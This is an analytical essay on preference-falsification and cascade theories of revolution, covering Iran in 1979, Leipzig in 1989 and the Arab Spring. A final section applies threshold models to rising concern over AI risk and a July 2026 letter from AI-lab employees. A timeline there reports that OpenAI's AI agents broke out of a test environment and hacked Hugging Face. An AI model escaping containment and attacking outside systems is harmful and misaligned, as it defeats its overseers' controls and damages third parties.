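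Olga may have forgotten how she voted. People who have come to admire a politician can easily imagine that they always did. Blair and colleagues distinguish such memory errors from lies told under pressure. One of Hale's results fits either explanation. People who already liked Putin in 2012 were more likely to become dissembling ralliers, but no more likely to become sincere ones. They may have found it easiest to join the crowd or to misremember having voted for him.

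Hale's finding could be compatible with the list experiments of early 2015, which indicated that Putin's support was genuine, although the two seem to clash. Someone who lied about a past vote but sincerely supports Putin now would count as a dissembler in Hale's study and a genuine supporter in Frye's. The figures could also be compatible if the dissemblers were lying about their present support. If 20 of every 100 Russians had rallied and 15 of those 20 were pretending, the gap would be 15 points, just within the margin of error of the January 2015 experiment.

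The evidence for a chain of influence is less direct than the evidence for dissembling. The share of people who thought that most Russians approved of Putin rose from 47% in 2012 to 84% in 2015, and Hale finds that television and social media encouraged the belief that supporting him was socially desirable. He also measured patriotism, ethnic nationalism and fear of the West to compare his theory with the conventional one. However, interviewers asked about Putin as prime minister in 2012 and as president in 2015, and offered slightly different answers. The panel's interviews were three years apart, so they do not show whose views changed first. The annexation of Crimea affected all respondents, and could have raised both their support and their estimates of other people's support.

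In *Who Defects?*, an earlier study of movement in the opposite direction, Hale and Colton followed Russians through a wave of defections from Putin's party, United Russia, between 2008 and 2012. They conclude that some people changed their minds independently and some defected after seeing others do so. The early movers were typically younger and less vulnerable to social pressure, as threshold models predict. They also had less information of their own and depended more on watching others, which fits those models less well and suggests that some people were taking cues about what to believe.

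Survey experiments in Russia in 2020 and 2021 support that possibility. Describing Putin's ratings in a way that made them seem relatively low reduced support for him, while making them seem high had no effect. A list experiment indicated that the information had changed what people thought, not just what they dared to say. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given while public ones change, but here the private ones seem to have changed too.

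### What a null result means

Researchers sometimes find no gap between direct and indirect answers, and what this result shows depends first on the size of the study. In the invented example, 86% of respondents profess support when asked directly, and the list experiment's interval for support is 70–90%. These results rule out 30 points of hidden opposition among people who profess support, but not 10.

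Artificial deflation makes a leader look less popular in a list experiment, so it tends to create the appearance of falsification. If researchers find almost no gap between direct and list estimates despite it, as in Russia in 2015, the case for sincere support is stronger than the raw figures suggest. Fear can have the opposite effect, because people who suspect that the authorities can trace their answers may exaggerate their support on a list just as they do when asked directly. For this reason, the researchers who ran the online experiments in China treat their estimate of the Communist Party's support as an upper limit. A defender of the theory can use such fear to explain away any null result.

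Opposite lies can also cancel out. In the United States, a Democrat who suspects electoral fraud might hide it, while a Republican who doubts Donald Trump's claims of fraud might pretend to believe them. If equal numbers did so, the national total would be correct, and a list experiment on the whole population would not reveal the lies. Researchers would have to examine each party separately, which requires much larger samples.

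More importantly, people who are honest with an interviewer can still keep quiet among their neighbours. In Bursztyn's Saudi research, the list experiment gave almost no sign that men were lying about their views on women working outside the home, yet most of them misjudged what other men thought. A list experiment measures the gap between private opinion and what people tell a pollster, but a preference cascade depends on the gap between private opinion and what people show one another, which can be large even when polls are accurate.

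Finding a gap between public and private opinion would not be enough to forecast a cascade. Even if researchers learned that exactly 30% of a country secretly opposed its government, they would not know whether these opponents would speak out after seeing a hundred others do so or only after seeing a million. That depends on the rewards and punishments those people expect as well as on their opinions.

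### Opinions people have not formed

Blair and colleagues assume that each person has one true answer, which she either gives or conceals. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when people have no definite attitude, though such people will usually answer if asked. A list experiment also cannot reveal what people hide from themselves, because each person still knows what she is counting.

Unformed opinions create a problem for preference-cascade models. Suppose 10% of a town's residents oppose a new dam, 10% support it and the rest have never thought about it. A few residents protest, others hear their arguments, and within a month 70% publicly oppose the dam. From outside, this town looks the same as one where 70% had opposed the dam all along but kept quiet. A perfect survey taken before the protests would have found hidden opposition only in the second town.

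Researchers who arrive after the event will struggle to tell the towns apart, because people who have just made up their minds may say, and even believe, that they always felt this way. Many of Hale's ralliers gave this kind of account, so anyone who interviewed them only in 2015 would have recorded them as having voted for Putin in 2012.

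## Explaining revolutions after they happen

Historians nearly always study revolutions after they happen, and Kuran built his theory of preference falsification largely on their accounts. He wanted to know why revolutions that hardly anyone foresaw, such as those in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1979, look inevitable afterwards.

### Iran in 1979 and Eastern Europe in 1989

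Kuran has good evidence that Iran's revolution came as a surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In May 1978 the Shah's wife, Empress Farah, asked who Ayatollah Khomeini was. Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, told close associates that spring that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

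Kuran explains the revolution by arguing that many Iranians already opposed the Shah but hid it. When the Shah formed the Rastakhiz Party four years before the revolution, most politically prominent Iranians rushed to join, though many resented having to. Some senior officials criticised the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Several clerics who rose to power after the revolution had worked for organisations linked to the Shah's government.

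The Shah then made dissent safer. He gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military tribunals, acting first so that he would not appear to give in to President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. Later he wavered over using force against the growing crowds. In Kuran's model, these signs of weakness lowered thresholds and started a preference cascade. Khomeini helped by organising strikes and demonstrations that made the opposition look overwhelming, and by telling his followers to win over soldiers instead of attacking them.

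In *Now out of Never*, Kuran explains the events of 1989 the same way. Poland's Communists lost a partly free election in June, and by the end of the year Communist leaders had fallen in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signalled that he would not send troops to save them. Kuran thinks speed mattered too, because with more time Soviet conservatives might have removed Gorbachev and ordered in the Red Army.

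Gorbachev's signal was a common shock to every government in the region, which makes it harder to tell whether one collapse helped cause the next. A chain of influence running from Warsaw to Bucharest would produce several collapses within months, but so would five populations reacting separately to the same news from Moscow.

### What the unfalsifiability objection says

Slee (2012) argues in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that analysts can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising. Before the uprising, he says, a nation of people hiding their views looks the same as a nation of contented citizens.

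The objection is that a defender of the theory can explain any outcome. If the country stays calm, people are hiding their dissent. If they revolt, they have revealed it. If a protest begins and dies away, it fell short of the tipping point, and if the new government is popular, some of its supporters are hiding their loyalty to the old one. The defender can do this because he infers private opinion from the outcome. He says Iranians revolted because they had been hiding their opposition, but his evidence that they had been hiding it is that they revolted.

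Kuran does offer separate evidence of hidden opposition in Iran, such as the resentment of people who joined the Rastakhiz Party. But he takes it mostly from accounts published after the revolution, which his own theory gives reasons to distrust. He points out that after a revolution, people find it prudent to exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old order, so observers will overestimate how much dissent there was. Anyone who takes this seriously has to discount much of his evidence.

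Kuran also chose cases by their outcome. He says he restricts his attention to unanticipated revolutions, in the spirit of medical research into why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A medical researcher would also need to examine people who did not die. Suppose 10 of 100 dictatorships have revolutions, and historians find widespread hidden dissent in 8 of the 10. If 72 of the 90 calm countries had just as much hidden dissent, the rate would be 80% in both groups, and hidden dissent would not help predict where revolutions happen.

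Other theories of revolution have the same fault. Kuran himself complains that once a revolution has exposed a country's conflicts, almost any writer can explain it with almost any social theory. Jajcay's *Developing a Sounder Philosophical Foundation for Revolution Studies* finds that hardly any political scientists predict which country will have a revolution and when. Jajcay concludes that scientific laws of revolution are probably out of reach. He draws on Karl Popper, who held that a theory is unscientific if its supporters can twist any event to confirm it.

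Kuran's equations can pass Popper's test, because anyone who knows the private preferences, rewards and punishments in a group can use a threshold model to make a forecast that might be wrong, as Andreoni's team did with its students. The historical explanations fail the test because nobody measured those quantities independently of the revolution being explained.

### Will revolutions go on surprising people?

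Kuran did make one prediction, that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. He defended it in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) but accepted that observers can identify countries relatively prone to revolution. After the Arab uprisings began, he argued again in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011) that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from openly expressing their political preferences.

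The uprisings of 2011 fit the prediction that revolutions will come as a surprise, but they are weak evidence for hidden preferences, because rare events are surprising under almost any theory. If one dictatorship in 50 fell each year, a forecaster who always said "not this year" would be right 98% of the time, and every revolution would surprise him even if nobody had hidden an opinion.

Surprise can also be partial. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports that the share of West Germans who expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989, as Poland and the Soviet Union reformed. Their expectations had begun to move in the right direction, although most did not expect the reunification that came the next year. The survey question was about reunification, so the answers don't show whether people expected an uprising.

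Kuran's claim about proneness is more useful because it can be tested. A researcher could classify countries as prone or not prone, wait twenty years, and compare how often each group had a revolution. But if repression were the only criterion, nearly every dictatorship would count as prone. Kuran's 1989 article shows how hard it is to be more specific. It cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that very inefficient governments, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive as long as their ruling elites stay united. Albania's Communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's stayed in power for decades longer. Both countries were repressive and outwardly quiet in 1989, so an observer would have needed other information to tell them apart.

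In *Prediction in Macrosociology*, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that sociologists can predict such events if they have the right theory and accurate data. The paper appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in May 1995, as part of a symposium on prediction to which Kuran also contributed. Collins gave his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as an example. He had reasoned from geopolitics that a state that has to defend too much territory against too many rivals eventually exhausts its resources and breaks up.

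Collins and Kuran disagree less than they seem to. Collins could make his forecast without knowing anyone's private opinions, because armies, borders and resources are hard to hide. The forecast covered decades, so it could be right even if the month and manner of the collapse surprised everyone, as Kuran would expect. But a single success does not establish Collins's theory. Scholars are more likely to write articles about their forecasts that came true, so the forecasts that readers see, like the revolutions, have been selected by outcome. A proper test would count every state whose collapse the theory implied, including those that survived.

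Charles Tilly rejected the search for one model that fits every revolution. In *To Explain Political Processes*, he urged researchers to reconstruct the sequence of causes in each case and explain the links between them. Kuran's account of Petrograd in February 1917 shows the appeal of this approach. On the day the uprising began, people were queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers were in the streets, women left their factories early to march for Women's Day, and off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do. The combined crowd grew, the inexperienced regiments that had replaced the Tsar's usual troops disintegrated when they met it, and the dynasty fell within four days.

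A threshold model could describe how that crowd grew once it had formed. It cannot explain why so many people were outdoors that day or why the government had sent its best troops to the front. A large crowd also does not always bring a new government. Leon Trotsky noted that in Vienna in 1848 the workers were brave enough to defeat the old order but not organised enough to replace it. If Tilly is right, a cascade may be one step in such a sequence, and researchers should test that step by asking whether one group's action brought out the next.

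One of the three published comments on the symposium contrasted sociologists' persuasive accounts of past revolutions with their much poorer record of predicting new ones. A good account of a past revolution is therefore weak evidence that its author could have predicted it.

### Participants who did not know what they would do

Kurzman doubts that anyone can explain a revolution even after it happens. He assumes that every explanation implies something about what was in people's minds. If economic hardship caused a revolution, for example, enough people must have acted because of it, consciously or not. Researchers can therefore check an explanation against what participants thought and felt.

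Kurzman finds that people in the Iranian Revolution were mostly confused, which he distinguishes from ordinary uncertainty. A football fan doesn't know who will win but knows the rules, while people in a revolution sense that the rules have changed. The writer Mahmud Golabdareh'i recalled his brother warning one night in December 1978 that troops would shoot at everyone the next day from rooftops and helicopters. In early February 1979, days before the monarchy fell, a newspaper columnist was still asking whether there would be a fight.

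Kurzman then asks what a threshold theorist would have learned in 1977 by surveying people about whether they supported protest, how large a protest they would join, and whether they expected it to get that big. He argues that the answers would have been useless, because the protests changed what people would have said. Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal opposition leader, still wanted a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978, but sided with Khomeini in October. A man in Tehran said that his wife, now an Islamist activist, had cared mainly about clothes a year earlier. Kurzman interprets these cases as people changing their preferences, not just revealing them.

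Finally, Kurzman argues that explaining an event means making a "retroactive prediction" that anyone who had known the causes would have expected it. But Iranians lived through all the supposed causes of their revolution and remained unsure of the outcome until the end. He concludes that those causes mattered less than scholars think, and offers an "anti-explanation", which describes the confusion without claiming that anything made the outcome likely.

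Kuran's reply is that Iranians did not know one another's private opinions, and people without that knowledge should be confused, so his theory accounts for the confusion that Kurzman uses against it. Kurzman asks in turn what outsiders can know about the situation that Iranians did not, apart from the outcome. The answer could be private opinion, if somebody had measured it. Nobody cited on either side did so in Iran, so Kuran's reply is plausible but unsupported there.

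People may have thresholds even if they can't state them. Someone who has never been in a burning building can't say how much smoke would make her leave, yet an experimenter might find the level. People's changes of mind are a more serious problem, because a threshold that moves every few weeks can't be used for a forecast, even if it is real at each moment. Kuran partly allows for such changes. His equations treat private preferences as given, but he says that revolutionary leaders work to change them and that Khomeini did so brilliantly. The more weight he gives to Khomeini's persuasion, though, the less his explanation depends on opposition that already existed.

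Some of Kurzman's own evidence supports threshold models, though it also comes from accounts given after the event. A cement factory worker said he spoke up once he was certain that the people were not for the Shah. Another Iranian said that after 8 September 1978, when troops shot protesters in Tehran, people "expressed their inside on the outside", which is close to a definition of a preference cascade.

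Other evidence counts against Kuran's account of the trigger. Some liberals said in 1977 that protest had become easier, but Kurzman finds almost no sign of that belief after the Shah cracked down in November. In 1978, when the movement grew into a general strike, Iranians still feared repression but protested anyway. A defender of the model could argue that larger crowds may have made up for the greater danger, but then the Shah's loosening of controls was not what kept the revolution growing.

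Kurzman concedes that he can't generalise from one revolution, and he limits his claim to breaks with routine. He could estimate roughly how many marchers it would take for him to join a demonstration in Washington, because he knows what such a march is like. Thresholds may therefore be easiest to measure for the kinds of protest least likely to bring down a government.

### Cascade accounts of the Arab Spring

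The Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to fit cascade models well. They were sudden, they spread between countries, and strong opposition organisations played little part in their early stages. Many commentators added that social media had let people discover how many others shared their anger.

Slee objects that this conclusion is built into the models. A simulation of an uprising as a network of people passing information will show that information and connections matter, because it contains little else. It leaves out organisations, symbols and group identity, all of which historians of protest consider important. This is a fair warning about simulations, but it doesn't show that cascades did not occur. Slee has no turnout or opinion data from the uprisings, and he admits that his case would be stronger if he had an alternative model that also produced sudden change.

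Slee points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled, because a government that ignores a small protest may feel forced to crush a large one. Total arrests can rise with the size of a crowd while each person's risk falls. If police arrest 10 of 100 protesters, each faces a 10% risk, and if they arrest 500 of 100,000, each faces 0.5%. But if police ignore any crowd of 1,000 and attack any crowd of 100,000, injuring 2,000 people, each person's risk of injury rises from zero to 2% as the crowd grows. Whether larger crowds are safer depends on how the government responds, which cascade modelers usually assume rather than measure.

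Slee also doubts that "private" support is a useful idea. He quotes the political scientist Xavier Marquez on Libya, where people in Tripoli seemed to support Muammar Gaddafi until he fell and to oppose him afterwards. Marquez thinks it is slightly absurd to ask how many had "really" supported him, because obedience comes from fear, money, habit and belief together. Kuran has a reasonable answer. He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Some people may have no settled view, but the question makes sense for the rest.

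Poland held something close to such a ballot in June 1989, and the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. That vote measured opinion before the Communists lost control of the government, so hindsight could not have shaped the result. By the same logic, Kuran argued in his 1995 book that a mistaken poll before Nicaragua's 1990 election was a sign of oppression by the Sandinista government. Slee thinks Kuran concluded this too quickly, and he has a point, because a poll can be wrong for many reasons besides fear. A gap between a poll and a secret ballot is a reason to look for preference falsification, as Frye's team did with placebo names in Russia.

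### Leipzig's Monday demonstrations

The best record in these debates of a growing crowd comes from Leipzig. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) recounts that half a million East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953 that the authorities violently suppressed. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until autumn 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. The crowds grew from several thousand in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

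These counts record what people did, so later memory cannot distort them as it does interviews. They also show each Monday's visible turnout coming before a larger one the next Monday, as a cascade requires. A chain of influence should produce that pattern, but so would a run of encouraging news. The authorities did not crack down on 9 October, and East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post nine days later. People who paid no attention to one another could have concluded from these events that marching had become safe. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare towns that heard the same national news but saw crowds of different sizes.

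Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, extended the record to 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. The crowds grew and shrank, which contradicts the simplest threshold model. Lohmann explains the decline by arguing that each march made public some of what individuals had privately learned about how bad the government was, and that once everyone knew, there was less reason to march.

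In Susanne Lohmann's theory, first set out in 1992, the effect of a march depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations. Moderates matter most, because everybody expects extremists to march anyway. A crowd of 20,000 where people expected 5,000 should therefore do more damage to a government than a crowd of 50,000 where they expected 60,000. This claim can be tested, but only with a record of what people expected before each march.

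To find out who had marched and why, Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, along with 209 members of opposition groups. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), they concluded that no group had organised the gathering of 9 October 1989. Opp and Gern's *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993) reports that, of the incentives studied, only political discontent had a major effect on taking part, and that its effect was larger among people who thought they had some influence. It also reports that networks of friends were the most important setting for mobilising people.

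The finding that discontented people were more likely to march fits Kuran's model, in which those who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds. The model fits badly with the finding that expecting repression made no difference to whether people marched. In his theory, people hide their opinions mainly out of fear, so those who feared more should have been less likely to march. This may be only because nearly everyone in Leipzig thought the early marches equally dangerous, so fear could not explain who marched.

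Opp and his colleagues asked these questions a year after the revolution had succeeded. Lohmann calls the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling" and doubts that people would have given the same answers if it had failed. Someone who marched and won may remember having been angrier, more influential or less afraid than they were. The interviews are still better evidence than the recollections of prominent Iranians, because the researchers drew a representative sample and included people who had stayed at home, though everyone they interviewed already knew the outcome.

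Lohmann also disputes the claim that marchers overestimated their own influence. She imagines ten people whose revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of joining, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A person joins if the chance that she will be the decisive third participant is greater than her cost. Three patterns of behaviour sustain themselves:

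| Chance that each person joins | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3.6% | about 0.5% |
| 28% | about 57% |

Every person in this example judges her own influence correctly, so survey answers such as "my participation mattered" do not prove that respondents were mistaken. As in Kuran's case with three self-sustaining levels, the rows differ only in what people expect of one another. Lohmann acknowledges that models of this kind do not explain very large crowds well, because one person's chance of being decisive among 300,000 is tiny.

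### Opinion measured before the uprising

Kuran's theory implies that many people privately opposed the government before the revolution. That claim could turn out to be false, and researchers had gathered some evidence on it in Eastern Europe before the revolutions there. *Now out of Never* cites Henry Hart's 1983 report, "The Tables Turned", on how people from Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria would vote if they could. It found that the Communists would have done very badly. The respondents were travellers in the West, so they were not a representative sample of the population.

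Kuran also used data from East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig. Lohmann notes that the institute usually surveyed more than 1,000 young people at a time, in writing and in groups to keep the answers anonymous, though the samples were not representative by Western standards. Young people's identification with the East German state fell steeply in the second half of the 1980s.

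These figures support the claim that opposition existed before 1989 and contradict Slee's claim that nobody could have observed it. They also suggest that many young East Germans turned against the state only a few years before the marches, and that the public had therefore not all been hiding the same opinion for decades. Kuran's theory allows for this, since opinions may change in private before anyone speaks out.

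Slee also argues that hidden dissent no longer explains the surprise if it can be observed, but overlooks who could observe it. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried an instruction to pollsters not to share it even with friends and acquaintances, and Lohmann believes that most East Germans knew nothing of the polls taken there. Governments and researchers could therefore have evidence of discontent while citizens did not know one another's views.

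That evidence did not enable governments to foresee the uprisings, partly because, like the list experiments, it measured opinions and not thresholds.

Kuran cites no comparable polls for Iran, and Kurzman thinks most Iranians would have been too afraid to answer a survey about revolution in 1977. The claim that a majority had secretly opposed the Shah for years still depends mainly on what people said after he had gone.

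## Using the models to forecast concern about AI

The best-known argument about when people will show alarm over AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. He argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Grace (2021), in a reply published by the research group AI Impacts, takes him to mean that no development in AI will prove the danger so clearly that alarm becomes common knowledge and stops being embarrassing.

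Yudkowsky relied on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. When all three people were real participants, five of the eight groups did nothing. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, he argues, but it lets people leave without losing face.

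The basic threshold model cannot explain why a student alone behaved differently from a student beside two impassive actors. Both saw nobody acting, so a fixed threshold would have made them behave alike. People who visibly do nothing must therefore have an influence of their own. Forecasts of concern about AI may need to count the unworried colleagues someone sees as well as the worried ones.

Grace tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when they fear looking scared, but she doubts that alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed put while an alarm rang. She also argues that if people sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm doesn't create common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because someone who hears it can't be sure that the others think so. It may help more modestly by giving a cautious person objective evidence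 to point to, and such evidence can build up gradually.

In her account, concern ratchets upwards without people waiting for a signal, as evidence accumulates and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. She is agnostic about whether AI will ever have a fire alarm, and concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". Even if dangers rarely come with alarms, it doesn't follow that people respond to them in time.

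Both accounts fit a threshold model, but with different distributions of thresholds. Yudkowsky's resembles the crowd in which everybody is waiting for one other person to act. In Grace's, thresholds are spread widely and fall as evidence mounts, so participation rises gradually. Slowly rising concern would favour Grace's account, but not conclusively, because Granovetter's crowd with thresholds on a bell curve also changes slowly before it jumps.

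### Who has forecast a sudden shift

Most claims about a sudden shift in concern about AI are that it has already begun. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had reached a "historic tipping point", but did not specify what level of support that meant or what would happen beyond it. Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI Global, made a similar claim that autumn in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*: "Suddenly we have a large fraction of the world population that is waking up."

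Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, came closer to a forecast. After employees of AI companies published an open letter in July 2026, he revised his probabilities for several possible futures, which he called "just guesses". These probabilities concern how governments and companies will handle AI, not how many people will voice concern. The blogger thezvi, who reports the revision in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it mixes the effect the letter may have with the discovery that such a letter was possible. Threshold models need to separate the same two things, because a new signature may lead others to sign and also shows that at least one person's threshold was low enough.

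None of these people gives a threshold distribution, and nobody appears to have published one for any group whose concern about AI is being forecast. A forecaster who says that concern is about to cascade is therefore using the models' terms without the distribution needed to derive a prediction from them.

### Evidence that concern is hidden

Surveys of AI experts are the usual evidence that many people have worries they do not voice. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 78% of whom agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

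That wording is about what researchers in general should do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and goes months without thinking about it, can still agree because concern sounds responsible. Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them probably had no settled opinion to hide, like the residents who had never thought about the dam.

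Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers open-ended questions. Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but they measure what comes to mind first. For example, 78 of 100 researchers might tick "agree" when a questionnaire mentions catastrophe, but when asked to name their main worry in their own words, 60 might write about misinformation and only 5 about catastrophe. A forecaster who treated the first result as private opinion and the second as public opinion would wrongly infer 73 percentage points of hidden concern, even if every researcher had answered both surveys honestly.

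Wording also matters when surveys ask for probabilities. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The extra words may have made the danger easier to picture. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did not.

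These surveys suggest that many researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, but they don't show that researchers hide this view. Some of the most prominent had already stated it publicly. In May 2023, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

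A gap between private and public answers is evidence of preference falsification only if comparable people answered the same question. Comparing an anonymous survey of one group with the public statements of another meets neither condition. For instance, 78% of Field's experts agreed with his statement that researchers should be concerned. On the first day of the July letter, which asked the US government for something specific, about 4% of the staff of three large AI companies signed it. The 74-point difference does not show that staff were afraid to sign, because different people were responding to different statements. Ticking a box is also easier than joining a public list, and the 96% who did not sign include people who never saw the letter, people outside research, and people who disagreed.

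A proper test would randomly assign employees of one company to state their view of AI either privately or in front of colleagues, then compare the answers. A third group could answer a list experiment. Researchers would also ask everyone to guess how many colleagues agree, as Bursztyn's team did in Riyadh.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the best case so far for seeing what the models add. Its signers, all employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

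| Date in 2026 | What happened | Signatures published |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face | |
| Before 28 July | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic circulate the petition | |
| 28 July | Organisers publish the letter, and both companies endorse it | 1,134 |
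| 29 July | | 1,224 |
| 2 August | | 1,324 |

The organisers gathered most of the signatures privately. Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, relaying a Bloomberg story from before the launch, describes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic circulating the petition and sharing it with staff at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gives a launch-day total of 1,134, about 86% of the total Willison (2026) gives for 2 August.

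At least four explanations could account for these signatures, separately or together.

| Explanation | Expected order of signers | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | People with strong views or little to lose, then more cautious colleagues who know about the earlier signers | Growth speeds up as the known total rises |
| Common shock | Unrelated to how many colleagues have signed | A burst at every company soon after 21 July, then a decline |
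| Organised recruitment | The organisers' contacts and the people they most want | A batch after each approach, many of them before launch |
| Lower risk once employers endorsed | Cautious staff at the endorsing companies | A jump at OpenAI and Anthropic after the endorsements, and little change elsewhere |

The strongest evidence is for organised recruitment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement. Without organisers, a list of more than a thousand people at competing companies could not be put together in a day. As thezvi notes, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the best-known names signed.

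Recruitment explains how the petition reached people but not why they agreed to sign. It can also involve a cascade. An organiser who shows a hesitant researcher a list of 200 colleagues who have already signed may bring her to her threshold, while one who shows her only the text can't. Without a record of what each person saw, outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. Publishing all the names at once also meant that nobody had to take a public position alone, which is the risk that keeps Chwe's protesters at home.

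### What the signature counts can and cannot show

The breach was an obvious common shock. OpenAI disclosed it a week before the launch, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it appears to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. Some signers say that events changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big gains in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

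People with no connection to the letter responded to the same events. Formosa Deportiva reports that new volunteers for PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A shock would produce this pattern, but a cascade could too, because Coxon's resignation was a public act by an insider, an early move that could bring others to their thresholds. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Even weekly counts can't separate the effects of the news, Coxon's example and PauseAI's recruiting.

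The shock also can't explain everything about the letter. Anthropic had called for a way to pause in June. Nobody has published when signing began, so some people may have signed before OpenAI's disclosure. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed in Nolan's article that many signers felt a general unease with many causes. If he is right, the breach may have moved only people who were already close to signing.

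OpenAI's and Anthropic's public endorsements came too late to explain most of the signatures. Neither company had commented publicly when Bloomberg reported that staff were circulating the petition. Both endorsed it on launch day, by which time about 1,100 people had signed. The public endorsements could account for at most the 190 names added over the next five days, 14% of the total on 2 August.

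However, staff may have received the signal earlier by other routes. Anthropic's employees could tell from its position in June that signing would not contradict the company. Amodei himself signed, though it is unclear when his staff found out. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he credited the company's researchers. Either way, signing looked less like defiance than it would have a year before.

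The shares of staff who signed fit that account. Andrew Trask counted signers by company on the evening of 28 July and divided by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had taken the clearest position and had the highest share. But it may also attract people who were already worried about AI, just as people choose friends like themselves, and the organisers may have had better contacts there. Comparing companies at a single moment can't separate these possibilities. An employer's approval was not essential, at least for senior staff. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly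 filled with doom".

Anonymous signatures offer a better test. *Pacing the Frontier*, by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter were willing to be counted but not identified, perhaps because they feared their employer, disliked publicity or worried about online abuse. If the endorsements made signing safer, some of the 267, especially those at OpenAI and Anthropic, should later have added their names, and new signers should have been less likely to sign anonymously. Comparing this copy with a later one would test both predictions.

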